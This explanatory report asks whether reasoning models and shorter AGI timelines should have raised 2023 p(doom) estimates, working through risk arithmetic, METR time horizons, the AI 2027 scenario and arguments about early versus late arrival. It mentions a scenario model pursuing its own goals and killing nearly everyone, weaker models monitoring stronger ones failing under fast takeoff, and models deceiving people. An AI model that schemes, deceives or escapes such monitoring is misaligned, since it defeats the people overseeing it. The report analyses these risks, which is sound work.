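# Did reasoning models and shorter timelines raise the AI risk estimates of 2023?

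## What were the 2023 estimates, and what happened in AI after them?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term began as half-joking shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum long concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, where a user apparently coined it in a 2009 comment. It reached the newspapers in 2023, when researchers and company executives began to state such probabilities in public and many said they had grown more worried. From late 2024, AI developers released a new kind of system called reasoning models, and many forecasters moved up the date at which they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. It is hard to tell whether the same people then raised their probabilities again, because even people who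 give the same number are often answering different questions.

The rise of 2023 followed the release of two products by OpenAI, a company in San Francisco: the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Neither came close to AGI, but both could hold a conversation and write working code, and people who had expected such abilities to take decades had to revise their expectations. An open letter that spring called for a pause on large AI experiments. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics replied that the companies would benefit if the public thought their products were all-powerful.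 The statement contains no probability, so someone with a p(doom) of 1% could sign it as honestly as someone at 90%. People gave their estimates separately, in interviews, blog posts and surveys.

### What a p(doom) figure covers

Before anyone can compare two figures, the outcome, the deadline and the condition have to match.

Some people use "doom" to mean the death of every human being, while others include futures in which people live on but have permanently lost control of events. Even one person's estimates for these outcomes can differ widely. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave about 20% for extinction and about 50% for humanity somehow ruining its future irreversibly within ten years of building powerful AI. The confusion continued after 2023. When the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote in November 2026 that he feared humanity "might no longer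 be in control of our future" within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), reprints the exchange and separates several events that people conflate, among them a point of no return, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. These events need not happen in the same year.

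A deadline figure is the probability of catastrophe before a fixed date, which may be 2100, ten years from the day of the interview, or a century away. Some estimates have no deadline. A conditional figure is the probability that things go wrong once someone has built powerful AI, whenever that happens. Speakers often leave out the condition, and listeners supply their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each tell an interviewer "20%". Ana means there is a 20% chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2100. She thinks there is an even chance that AGI arrives by then, and that only AGI could kill everyone, so her estimate implies a 40% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by then. Ben means that if somebody builds AGI, there is a 20% chance that people permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they survive. If he also gives AGI an even chance by 2100, his probability of such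 a loss by that year is at most 10%, and his probability of extinction is lower still. An article that printed the two figures side by side would make Ana and Ben appear to agree, even though their estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

A vague p(doom) figure is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, but a change in one person's figure can still be a good sign that their view has changed, provided the question stayed the same. This report can therefore use such changes, although some critics consider the term useless or think that stating a p(doom) mainly signals membership of a group that takes the subject seriously.

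### Reasoning models and agents

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict text, adjusting its internal parameters so that it gave a higher probability to whatever came next in an enormous body of writing. It then refined the model with human feedback through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. People rated answers, and the rewards depended largely on which ones they preferred.

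In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Like earlier language models, a reasoning model is first trained to predict text, but its developers then add a lot of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. When an attempt ends in a correct answer, training makes similar steps more likely, and over many attempts the model gets better at trying other approaches and correcting its mistakes. OpenAI did not publish most of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one for its R1 model in January 2025. Developers now had two new uses for computing power: more of this training and longer reasoning on each question.

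OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. By then o3 could search the web and run code while reasoning, which brought it close to being an agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. It consists of a model and a program, often called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

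Early agents for the general public were disappointing. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, had trouble attracting users. Coding agents did far better, and by 2026 AI companies were using them to build the next generation of models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, in which staff with access to the company's best unreleased model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves little weight. Human researchers still directed the work. Progress in mathematics was easier for outsiders to see. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, in a form that a computer can check.

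### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do each task and takes an average of their successful times. It then sets an agent to work on the same tasks, with six runs at each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

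p(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^b),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half.

GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) adopted in January. The original 2025 paper put o3 at around 110 minutes on the earlier set. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The horizon grew roughly 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every four and a half months. The 2025 paper had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with some sign of acceleration from 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing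 budgets and companies can no longer scale it up so cheaply.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists many cautions about interpreting these numbers. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works unattended for 12 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The people METR timed had no prior context for the tasks, and an employee who knew the project would often need less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Agents do worse on messier work, and markedly worse when people judge the whole result.

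Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was only about 70 minutes. METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long, which makes the measure less useful for the most capable models.

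Other researchers disagree about whether METR's chart overstates or understates what AI can do. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that the chart greatly overstates the length of real research task an AI can handle, and that the gap is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon at around 20 times METR's value on software tasks with results that are cheap and easy to check, but at a half to a third of METR's value on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. It reports no sign that the gap on those company tasks is growing quickly. The evidence supports a very large increase in the horizon since GPT-4, but the present level is uncertain. A single horizon figure is therefore not enough to predict when AGI will arrive, though many people's forecasts rely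 on one.

### AI 2027 and the pace of events

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) recommends Kokotajlo largely because of an earlier scenario that, by the post's account, described the following years in a basically reasonable way. Astral Codex Ten is Alexander's blog, so the recommendation comes from a colleague.

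The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose agents become good at AI research and speed up work on their own successors. China steals one of the models. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems go from automating all coding to far surpassing people at everything, a transition forecasters call takeoff. In the autumn the company's researchers find evidence that their most advanced model is working toward its own goals, and the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its systems, which leaves a small group with immense power. When Kokotajlo and Lifland posted the story to the Effective Altruism Forum, they said they were highly uncertain and hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality".

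*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group had predicted a score of 85% on a standard coding test by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure makes the scenario look more accurate than it was, since much of the figure rests on measures such as benchmarks and data centres. The increase in how much AI speeds up AI research, which is central to the scenario, was only 17% of what had been predicted. A reply from the scenario's side pointed out that revenue had since risen above the forecast.

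That assessment reversed in November 2026. METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved over the past year at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

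The 65% averages many measures up to the end of 2025, while the five months come from one measure at one company. The scenario depends on that measure, so the later result matters more if it holds, but outsiders can hardly check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material allowed several interpretations.

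### A test for a second rise

People who stated a p(doom) in 2023 have since had plenty of reason to reconsider it. To see whether estimates rose, we can compare the figures that the same person or panel gave before and after the release of o1 in September 2024, in answer to an identically worded question.

Few figures fully meet this standard. People who gave only one estimate are excluded. If a survey recruits new respondents, its results may change because different people answered. The same wording can also cover different periods, since "within ten years" meant by 2033 to a person asked in 2023 and means by 2036 to a person asked in 2026. Politics and company behaviour changed over the same years too, so a real rise may have nothing to do with reasoning models, and the reasons people give matter as well as their numbers.

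An estimate could also rise for two different reasons, as Ana and Ben illustrate. Ana's estimate has a deadline, so if o1 and its successors persuade her that AGI will probably arrive well before 2100, she may go above 20% without changing her mind about how dangerous AGI would be. Ben's estimate assumes that AGI arrives, so news about the date won't change it unless he thinks an early arrival is itself more dangerous. His estimate could also rise if the new systems taught him something worrying about AI that would hold in any year.

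## Does an earlier arrival date raise the probability of catastrophe by arithmetic alone?

It can, but the size of the rise depends on whether the estimate has a deadline and on how much safer the person thinks AGI would be if it came later. One formula covers every case. Divide the future into periods and give each period two numbers: the probability *w* that AGI first arrives in it, and the conditional risk *r*, which is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives then. The total risk *R* is the sum of the products:

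*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

The *w* values are the person's timeline. They add up to 100% for someone who is sure that AGI will arrive eventually. For anyone else, the remainder is the probability that nobody ever builds it, which adds nothing to *R*. The formula also leaves out dangers other than AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying advanced AI could increase some of those dangers.

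### One forecaster's numbers

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, supplied numbers for this formula more than two months before ChatGPT came out. Posting as elifland (2022) in *Forecasting thread*, he asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods. He knew of no earlier survey on how the risk varied with AGI's arrival date. He also gave his own answers and a rough probability of AGI arriving in each period. The last column below is an invented timeline for someone who now expects AGI much sooner.

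| AGI arrives | Lifland's conditional risk | Lifland's timeline, 2022 | Shorter timeline (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 30% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 8% |

With Lifland's own timeline, the products are 0.65, 4.8, 15.4, 12.5 and 17.1 percentage points, which add up to 50.45%. The decimals mean little, because Lifland called the forecast exploratory and checked the sum against the overall guess of about 50% he had started from.

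The weights in his forecast add up to 100%, so they give no probability to AGI never arriving. If 10 of the 38 points he put after 2060 belonged to "never", his total would drop by 4.5 points to about 46%. He also didn't define AGI, and didn't answer in the thread when a reader asked for his definition. The definition affects both columns, because a less demanding one brings the arrival date forward and probably makes the first system that meets it less dangerous. Lifland told another reader that he wasn't confident the first misaligned AGI (one with goals its developers did not intend) could cause an existential catastrophe, especially if "AGI" meant something fairly weak.

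The invented timeline moves the median arrival date much earlier, from around 2050 under Lifland's 2022 weights to 2030.

### If the danger is the same at every date

Suppose a person thinks AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Then *r* is the same in every period and comes out of the sum as a common factor:

*R* = *r* × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) = *r* × (probability that AGI ever arrives)

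Someone who is sure AGI will come, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it does, has a total risk of 50% whether it comes early or late. Bringing the median forward by 20 years gives this person less time before a possible catastrophe, and perhaps good reason to be more frightened, but no reason to state a higher probability.

Evidence that shortens timelines can still raise the total risk if it also makes AGI seem more likely to arrive at all. A person who doubted in 2022 that AGI was possible might raise their probability that it ever arrives from 80% to 95% after watching a reasoning model solve hard mathematics problems. If they put the risk of catastrophe given AGI at 50% regardless of when it arrives, their total would rise from 40% to 47.5%. That increase comes from a change of view about whether AGI will arrive, not when, but the same news often changes both beliefs, and few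 people who announce shorter timelines separate the two.

### What a deadline does

A deadline figure counts only the periods up to the deadline, so bringing AGI's arrival forward moves probability into those periods from later ones. The next table holds the conditional risk at 50% in every period and assumes that any catastrophe follows AGI's arrival almost immediately.

| Catastrophe happens | Lifland's 2022 timeline | Shorter timeline |
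|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 4.5% | 25% |
| Before 2040 | 18.5% | 40% |
| Before 2060 | 31% | 46% |
| At any time | 50% | 50% |

A person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe before 2060 could therefore rise from 31% to 46% without the person becoming any more worried about AGI itself. Their estimate for 2030 would be more than five times as high as before. A newspaper reader who saw either change would probably conclude that the person had learned something alarming about the technology, when they had only learned that it might come sooner.

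Catastrophe might also come years after AGI. If the delay were ten years, only AGI that arrived before 2050 could cause a catastrophe before 2060. With the 2040–2060 weights spread evenly over those 20 years, an earlier arrival would raise the figure for 2060 from about 25% to 43%. The delay lowers both figures, but the rise is 18 points instead of 15.

Shorter timelines can raise someone's estimate of extinction by a given date only as far as the risk they assign if AGI arrives. Ana's 20% for extinction by 2100 came from a 50% chance of AGI by then and a 40% risk if it arrived. If she now thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2100, her estimate becomes 36%, and it can't exceed 40% unless she changes her mind about the danger. Someone who assigned the same 40% risk but was already 90% sure of AGI by 2100 when ChatGPT appeared would have started at 36%, so shorter timelines could add at most four points.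 For deadlines as distant as 2100, shorter timelines should raise the estimates of people who once thought AGI was far off or doubtful, and hardly affect those of people who already expected it within a few decades.

Dividing a person's deadline figure by their probability that AGI arrives before the deadline gives their average conditional risk over that time, which helps tell the two kinds of change apart. In the row for 2060, 31% divided by 62% and 46% divided by 92% both give 50%, so the whole rise came from the dates. If the result had gone up too, the person would also have come to think AGI more dangerous, or would have moved probability toward dates they already considered more dangerous. The check needs both numbers from the same person at both times, with the same definition of AGI, and people rarely supply all of this.

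### What happens if later is safer

Lifland's conditional risks fall from 65% to 45% as arrival gets later, mainly because he expected extra years to help with technical work on AI safety. When risk falls this way, an earlier arrival raises the total even if there is no deadline. With the shorter timeline, his five products become 0, 30, 16.5, 6 and 3.6 points, which total 56.1%. Moving the median two decades earlier adds less than six points.

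The rise is this small because of how much probability moved and how far up the curve it went. Between the two timelines, 44 points of probability change place. The periods 2025–2030 and 2030–2040 gain 42 and 2 points, while the other three lose 1, 13 and 30. The average conditional risk in the periods that gained, weighted by how much each gained, is 59.8%. In the periods that lost probability the corresponding average is 46.9%. The difference is about 12.8 points, and 44% of that is the rise of 5.65 points. In general, if *m* is the amount of probability that moves,

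rise in *R* = *m* × (average *r* where probability arrives − average *r* where it leaves)

Both averages must lie within the range of the curve, so the rise can be at most *m* times the gap between the highest and lowest conditional risk. In Lifland's case, that is 44% of 20 points, or 8.8 points.

Lifland's total is an average of his conditional risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. After 2024 ended without AGI, the largest one left was the 60% for 2025–2030. Someone with the same conditional risks who became certain that AGI would arrive before 2030 would therefore go from about 50% to only 60%. If that person announced a p(doom) of 80%, shorter timelines couldn't fully explain it.

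An earlier arrival date can raise the estimate in two ways at once, because more AGI arrives before the deadline and because risk is higher the sooner it arrives. If Lifland's figures counted only AGI that arrived before 2060, earlier arrival would raise the total from about 33% to 52.5%, and most of that 19-point rise would come from the deadline.

The formula treats all dates within each of the five periods alike, so moving AGI from 2039 to 2031 does not change the sum, though anyone who thinks more time reduces the risk would presumably say those eight years matter. If the risk falls smoothly as arrival gets later, the true effect of shorter timelines could be somewhat larger or smaller than the table gives, depending on how the probability of arrival is distributed within each period before and after the shift.

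### A steeper curve

Lifland's question soon moved to Metaculus, a website that collects and combines the public's probabilities for future events. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) opened on 8 October, and Daniel Kokotajlo announced it in Lifland's thread two days later. On 14 November 2025 the values were 50% for arrival before 2025, 50% for 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. These are very probably community predictions, which according to Metaculus' *FAQ* are medians of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

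With these values in place of Lifland's and the same two timelines, the total rises from 22.0% to 36.5%. This 14.5-point rise is more than twice the one on Lifland's curve, and it increases the total by about two thirds, compared with about a ninth for Lifland's. The starting figure is much lower than Lifland's because Metaculus forecasters think AGI after 2040 would be fairly safe, and most of the probability in Lifland's 2022 timeline falls after that year.

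The calculation extends the Metaculus values slightly, applying 15% to the centuries after 2099, because the last Metaculus period ends that year and Lifland's has no end. The curve also drops by 22 points between 2029 and 2030, and few people can believe that a delay of a few weeks, from late 2029 to early 2030, would make AGI that much safer. Some of that drop may have occurred because different people answered for different periods. Forecasters also have less incentive than usual to be accurate, because nobody will collect points if humanity is extinct.

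But the values date from more than a year after o1, when forecasters had already seen reasoning models and the first general-purpose agents. They still put the risk from AGI in the late 2020s at about three times the risk from AGI after 2040. Anyone who shares that view has a good arithmetical reason to raise their p(doom) when they come to expect AGI sooner.

### How much do people's curves differ?

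The table applies the two timelines to several of the named answers from the poll in Lifland's thread, to show how the same change of dates would affect different people. Names are as they appear in the poll, and the last two columns are totals with no deadline.

| Respondent | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 | Total, 2022 timeline | Total, shorter timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
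| HjalmarWijk | 92% | 88% | 70% | 45% | 25% | 48.3% | 72.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 60.7% | 77.5% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 34.6% | 44.6% |
| Richard Korzekwa | 59% | 39% | 27% | 18% | 14% | 21.1% | 30.9% |
| elifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50.5% | 56.1% |
| Quintin Pope | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| sbowman | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

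The table gives everyone Lifland's 2022 timeline, so the totals are not these people's own p(doom)s. Kokotajlo, for example, already expected AGI much sooner than Lifland did. If his 2022 timeline was closer to the shorter one, most of the rise in his row had happened before the thread began, and reasoning models could add little to his estimate just by shortening his timeline.

HjalmarWijk and Lifland start within about two points of each other, yet the shorter timeline adds 24 points to one total and under six to the other. We could infer almost nothing about how they should react to news about dates from the fact that both had a p(doom) of roughly 50% in 2022. A high estimate also needn't be sensitive to the date. Habryka's answers were among the highest, but they fell only from 92% for the two earliest periods to 89% for the 2030s and 87% for 2040–2060. At the low end, Quintin Pope thought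 AGI would probably turn out fine in any decade, and the shorter timeline raises his total by less than one point.

The shorter timeline lowers sbowman's total by about ten points, because this respondent considered AGI most dangerous if it arrives after 2060 and least dangerous if it arrives in the 2030s. Another respondent, matthew.vandermerwe, put the probability of catastrophe at 36% if AGI arrives in 2025–2030 and 63% if it arrives after 2060. Neither left a comment explaining why. Someone might think earlier arrival is safer because today's AI companies are unusually careful, or because AI built on models of human language is safer than whatever might replace it.

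Nearly 40 people answered for both 2025–2030 and the years after 2060, and all but these two gave a lower risk for the later arrival. The median drop was about 40 points, compared with 35 on Metaculus and 15 for Lifland. Lifland was therefore less sensitive to dates than most people who answered his poll, so the 14.5-point rise on the Metaculus curve is a better guide to how much an earlier date alone would raise a typical respondent's estimate. But the respondents were self-selected readers of two forums where concern about AI is common, and many gave conditional risks above 80% for an early arrival. Earlier dates can add fewer points to lower estimates. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, gave 12% for 2025–2030 and 4% after 2060, so even the most extreme change of dates could add only eight points to her total.

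### What if the same evidence changes the conditional risk?

All of these calculations change the timeline and leave the conditional risks alone, but real evidence usually changes both. Kokotajlo encountered this problem while answering the poll, when his figures for the two latest periods came out higher than he had expected. He had often said that things would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra, a researcher with a longer timeline, was right about the dates. But the poll asked him to suppose only that AGI arrived late, not that Cotra was right. Since he thought AGI was close, many of the worlds in which it took until 2042 were ones where something had gone wrong on the way. He gave the example of a frightening accident in 2025, followed by a 15-year ban on AI that lasts until North Korea builds it. By then the necessary computing power would be cheap, and he expected a faster takeoff and greater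 danger than in a world where progress had simply been slow.

So a person's conditional risk for a late arrival depends on why they think AGI would be late. Anyone whom o1 persuaded that AGI was technically within reach should revise both the probability of reaching 2050 without AGI and the conditional risk if it arrives then, because a late arrival would now mostly mean that somebody had stopped the work for decades. That could raise that conditional risk, as in Kokotajlo's example, or lower it, if the person thinks that governments able to hold back AI for so long would probably use the time well.

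Evidence about when AGI will arrive also tends to be evidence about the systems themselves. The models that convinced people AGI was near may also have changed their view of how hard such models are to supervise. On Lifland's curve, a small change in that view would outweigh the effect of earlier dates. If the same evidence lowered his conditional risk by about six points in every period, it would cancel the rise from 50% to 56%. If it raised the risk by ten points in every period, the total would reach 66%, and most of the increase would come from the new view of the danger. On the steeper Metaculus curve, forecasters would have to cut every conditional risk by about 40% to undo the effect of the earlier dates.

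## Is advanced AI more dangerous if it arrives sooner?

Most people who answered Lifland's poll thought advanced AI would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner, and on balance they were probably right. But much of the extra danger comes from things that tend to accompany an early arrival but don't always, especially a fast takeoff. If o1 led someone to expect AGI sooner, whether they should also have raised their estimate of conditional risk depends on their reasons for expecting it sooner.

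### Why less time could mean more risk

If AGI comes early, people will have done less work on making it safe, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Scott Alexander wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, early 2023) that within about a year, Metaculus forecasters had moved their expected date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from around 2043 to 2031. He suspected that they had overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. Hiring more researchers would make up only part of the difference, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

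Governments would also have less time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a group that studies how the world might handle very capable AI, compares three worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2027 world looks much like the present one. Few industries outside software have adopted AI widely, the US government has not invested heavily in safety research, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. By 2035, AI at today's level would have had a decade to spread through the economy, and officials time to learn what it can do.

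Daniel Kokotajlo gave similar reasons in a comment on a November 2022 online post. He wrote that earlier arrival and faster takeoff leave the world less time to prepare, react, and correct failures and bugs. He concluded that timelines, takeoff speeds and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", and was surprised that people's views on them weren't more correlated.

Kokotajlo's list combines the date of AGI with the speed of progress after it, and the speed may matter more. AGI in 2028 followed by ten years of gradual improvement would give people more chances to fix mistakes than AGI in 2040 followed by three months of explosive improvement. Forethought gives two reasons to expect faster progress after AGI if it arrives early. First, AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improvements take effect fastest,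 and AI will probably automate software work first, so an early takeoff would probably come mainly from better software. Second, if AI improvements are easy to find, people will reach AGI soon and later improvements will also come quickly.

A fast takeoff would weaken the most practical methods of supervision. Developers plan to use weaker models they already trust to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect important computer systems from them. This approach works best when the stronger model is only a little more capable. If capabilities jump, the trusted model may no longer be able to evaluate what the stronger one is doing.

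Extra years before advanced AI arrives only help if people use them. One alignment researcher told Alexander that the arguments for speeding up AI had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Forethought is fairly optimistic about how the coming years would be used. It estimates that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community would have two to six times the resources by the end. Governments and other donors would probably also be spending more by then. None of this is guaranteed, but it makes the extra years less likely to be wasted than they would have been before language models existed.

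### The case for an early start

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defended the opposite view in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because people can get used to weaker systems and write rules for them while the stakes are fairly low. He said many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and for takeoff to be slow. He thought an early start would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave less of a "compute overhang".

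A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use quickly once somebody discovered how. Suppose a company works out how to build AGI, but doing so takes nearly every chip it can afford. To go much further, it must buy more chips, which takes years and is hard to hide. Now suppose instead that all AI research stops for a decade while chips keep getting cheaper, and the company makes the same discovery at the end of that decade. It might own hundreds of times the computing power the method requires, and could train a far larger model within weeks. AGI would arrive ten years later, but takeoff would be much faster.

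Later that year, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructed the full argument. Neither of its two writers worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the conclusion. They conceded that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer still, but they argued that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer the world waits. They also argued that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and regulators can respond to dangers they can see.

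One reader of the post guessed that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as better hardware, so a pause in research would gain six months now and lose three months later. On that guess, a pause reduces the danger only if a month during takeoff is less than twice as useful for alignment research as a month beforehand. Another reader thought takeoff time was ten times as useful, in which case losing three months of it would be equivalent to losing thirty earlier months. The alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to saw much less advantage in working during takeoff. They already had plenty to do with existing models, and although better ones would probably help, the benefit was "not an overwhelming factor". Nobody has measured how much more useful takeoff time is, and the case for an early start depends heavily on it.

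### Objections to the overhang argument

Readers raised several objections in a LessWrong discussion of Altman's essay, *Sam Altman*. One thought he had it backwards, because if AGI arrives very soon, companies won't yet have bought nearly as many chips as they could, and the overhang will be large. Another replied that Altman was probably thinking of a long halt in research, during which hardware would improve until AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

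Both readers have a point, because they are describing different kinds of delay. Unused computing power builds up if people stop working on AI while chip makers carry on. If AI companies keep working and AGI proves difficult, they use the new chips as they arrive, so much less of an overhang builds up. The argument therefore counts against some pauses, but does little to show that AGI is more dangerous if it takes longer because it is harder to build. A government that wanted a pause could also limit chip production. One commenter on the outsiders' post thought this would be easier to coordinate than a limit on software, since chip production depends on a fragile supply chain that crosses several countries.

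Another LessWrong reader pointed out that Altman had since tried to raise money for making AI chips, which would increase the supply of computing power. That is odd for someone worried about an overhang, and several readers suspected that the argument was a justification for what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. This is a fair reason to distrust Altman on the subject, but it doesn't make the argument false.

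Alexander's main objection was that the argument doesn't support what OpenAI was doing. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had instead helped Microsoft launch a chatbot about three months after ChatGPT, and was already preparing GPT-4. He also noted that every version of the plan relies on companies later using their lead to work on safety and on governments responding sensibly. If either fails to do so, the world has given up the early years for no benefit.

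A commenter on the outsiders' post objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, so the chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and zero if they hurry. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and hurrying raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. On average, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. Holding back would be the better choice only if the first world were more than about 98% likely. This result depends almost entirely on the 50% figure, for which the commenter gave no evidence. If hurrying raised the chance of survival in the second world only from 5% to 6%, both policies would give the same average chance, 3%.

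Altman's argument is advice to people who can affect when AGI arrives. Someone revising their p(doom) after o1 is responding to new information about the technology, not choosing a date, and either good or bad news could imply the same earlier date. If o1 suggests that modest changes in training produce large gains, AGI is probably closer and the gains after it may also come quickly, which is the combination Kokotajlo feared.

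But AGI could also be closer because weaker AI systems already help with research. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff makes timelines shorter in this way. In a slow takeoff, useful AI assistants appear years before AGI and speed up the work that leads to it, while researchers get no such help before a sudden takeoff. Someone who moved their expected date for AGI forward for this reason would have no clear reason to raise their conditional risk estimate, and might lower it.

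### Fewer developers and familiar machines

In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, were working at the frontier of AI, and most acknowledged that the technology could be very dangerous. The outsiders' reconstruction emphasized this because a small group with similar concerns could agree to slow down more easily than a larger group that included Chinese companies. If AGI took another 15 years, many more developers might be able to build it.

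Alexander doubted that a lead would last even a few months. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models soon after OpenAI, and small start-ups had quickly matched its image generator. Later events supported him. DeepSeek published the method behind R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1, so people whose timelines shortened because of reasoning models soon learned that a Chinese company could build them too. AGI would probably still have fewer possible makers if it arrived early, but the difference is smaller than it looked in 2023, and a close race between a few companies may be no safer than a crowded field. One LessWrong reader thought the release of ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and worsened coordination.

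The argument that AGI would be safer if it arrived soon, because it would probably be built from today's family of language models, has held up better. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, recalled that a few years earlier the likely path to AGI had seemed to be agents trained from scratch to win games. Such agents would have known almost nothing about people, and researchers would have had to teach them human values from the beginning. Language models already contain detailed knowledge of what people want. Forethought calls this argument the most convincing reason to think early arrival is safer, since an AGI built in 2045 might come from a different family of models.

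A capable model could know what people want without wanting it too, and could use that knowledge to deceive them. Developers have also moved somewhat away from the method Leike was praising, since reasoning models rely more on reinforcement learning. The argument gives some reason to lower risk estimates for early dates, but only to the extent that the first AGI still resembles the models researchers have been studying.

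### Could later arrival bring other dangers?

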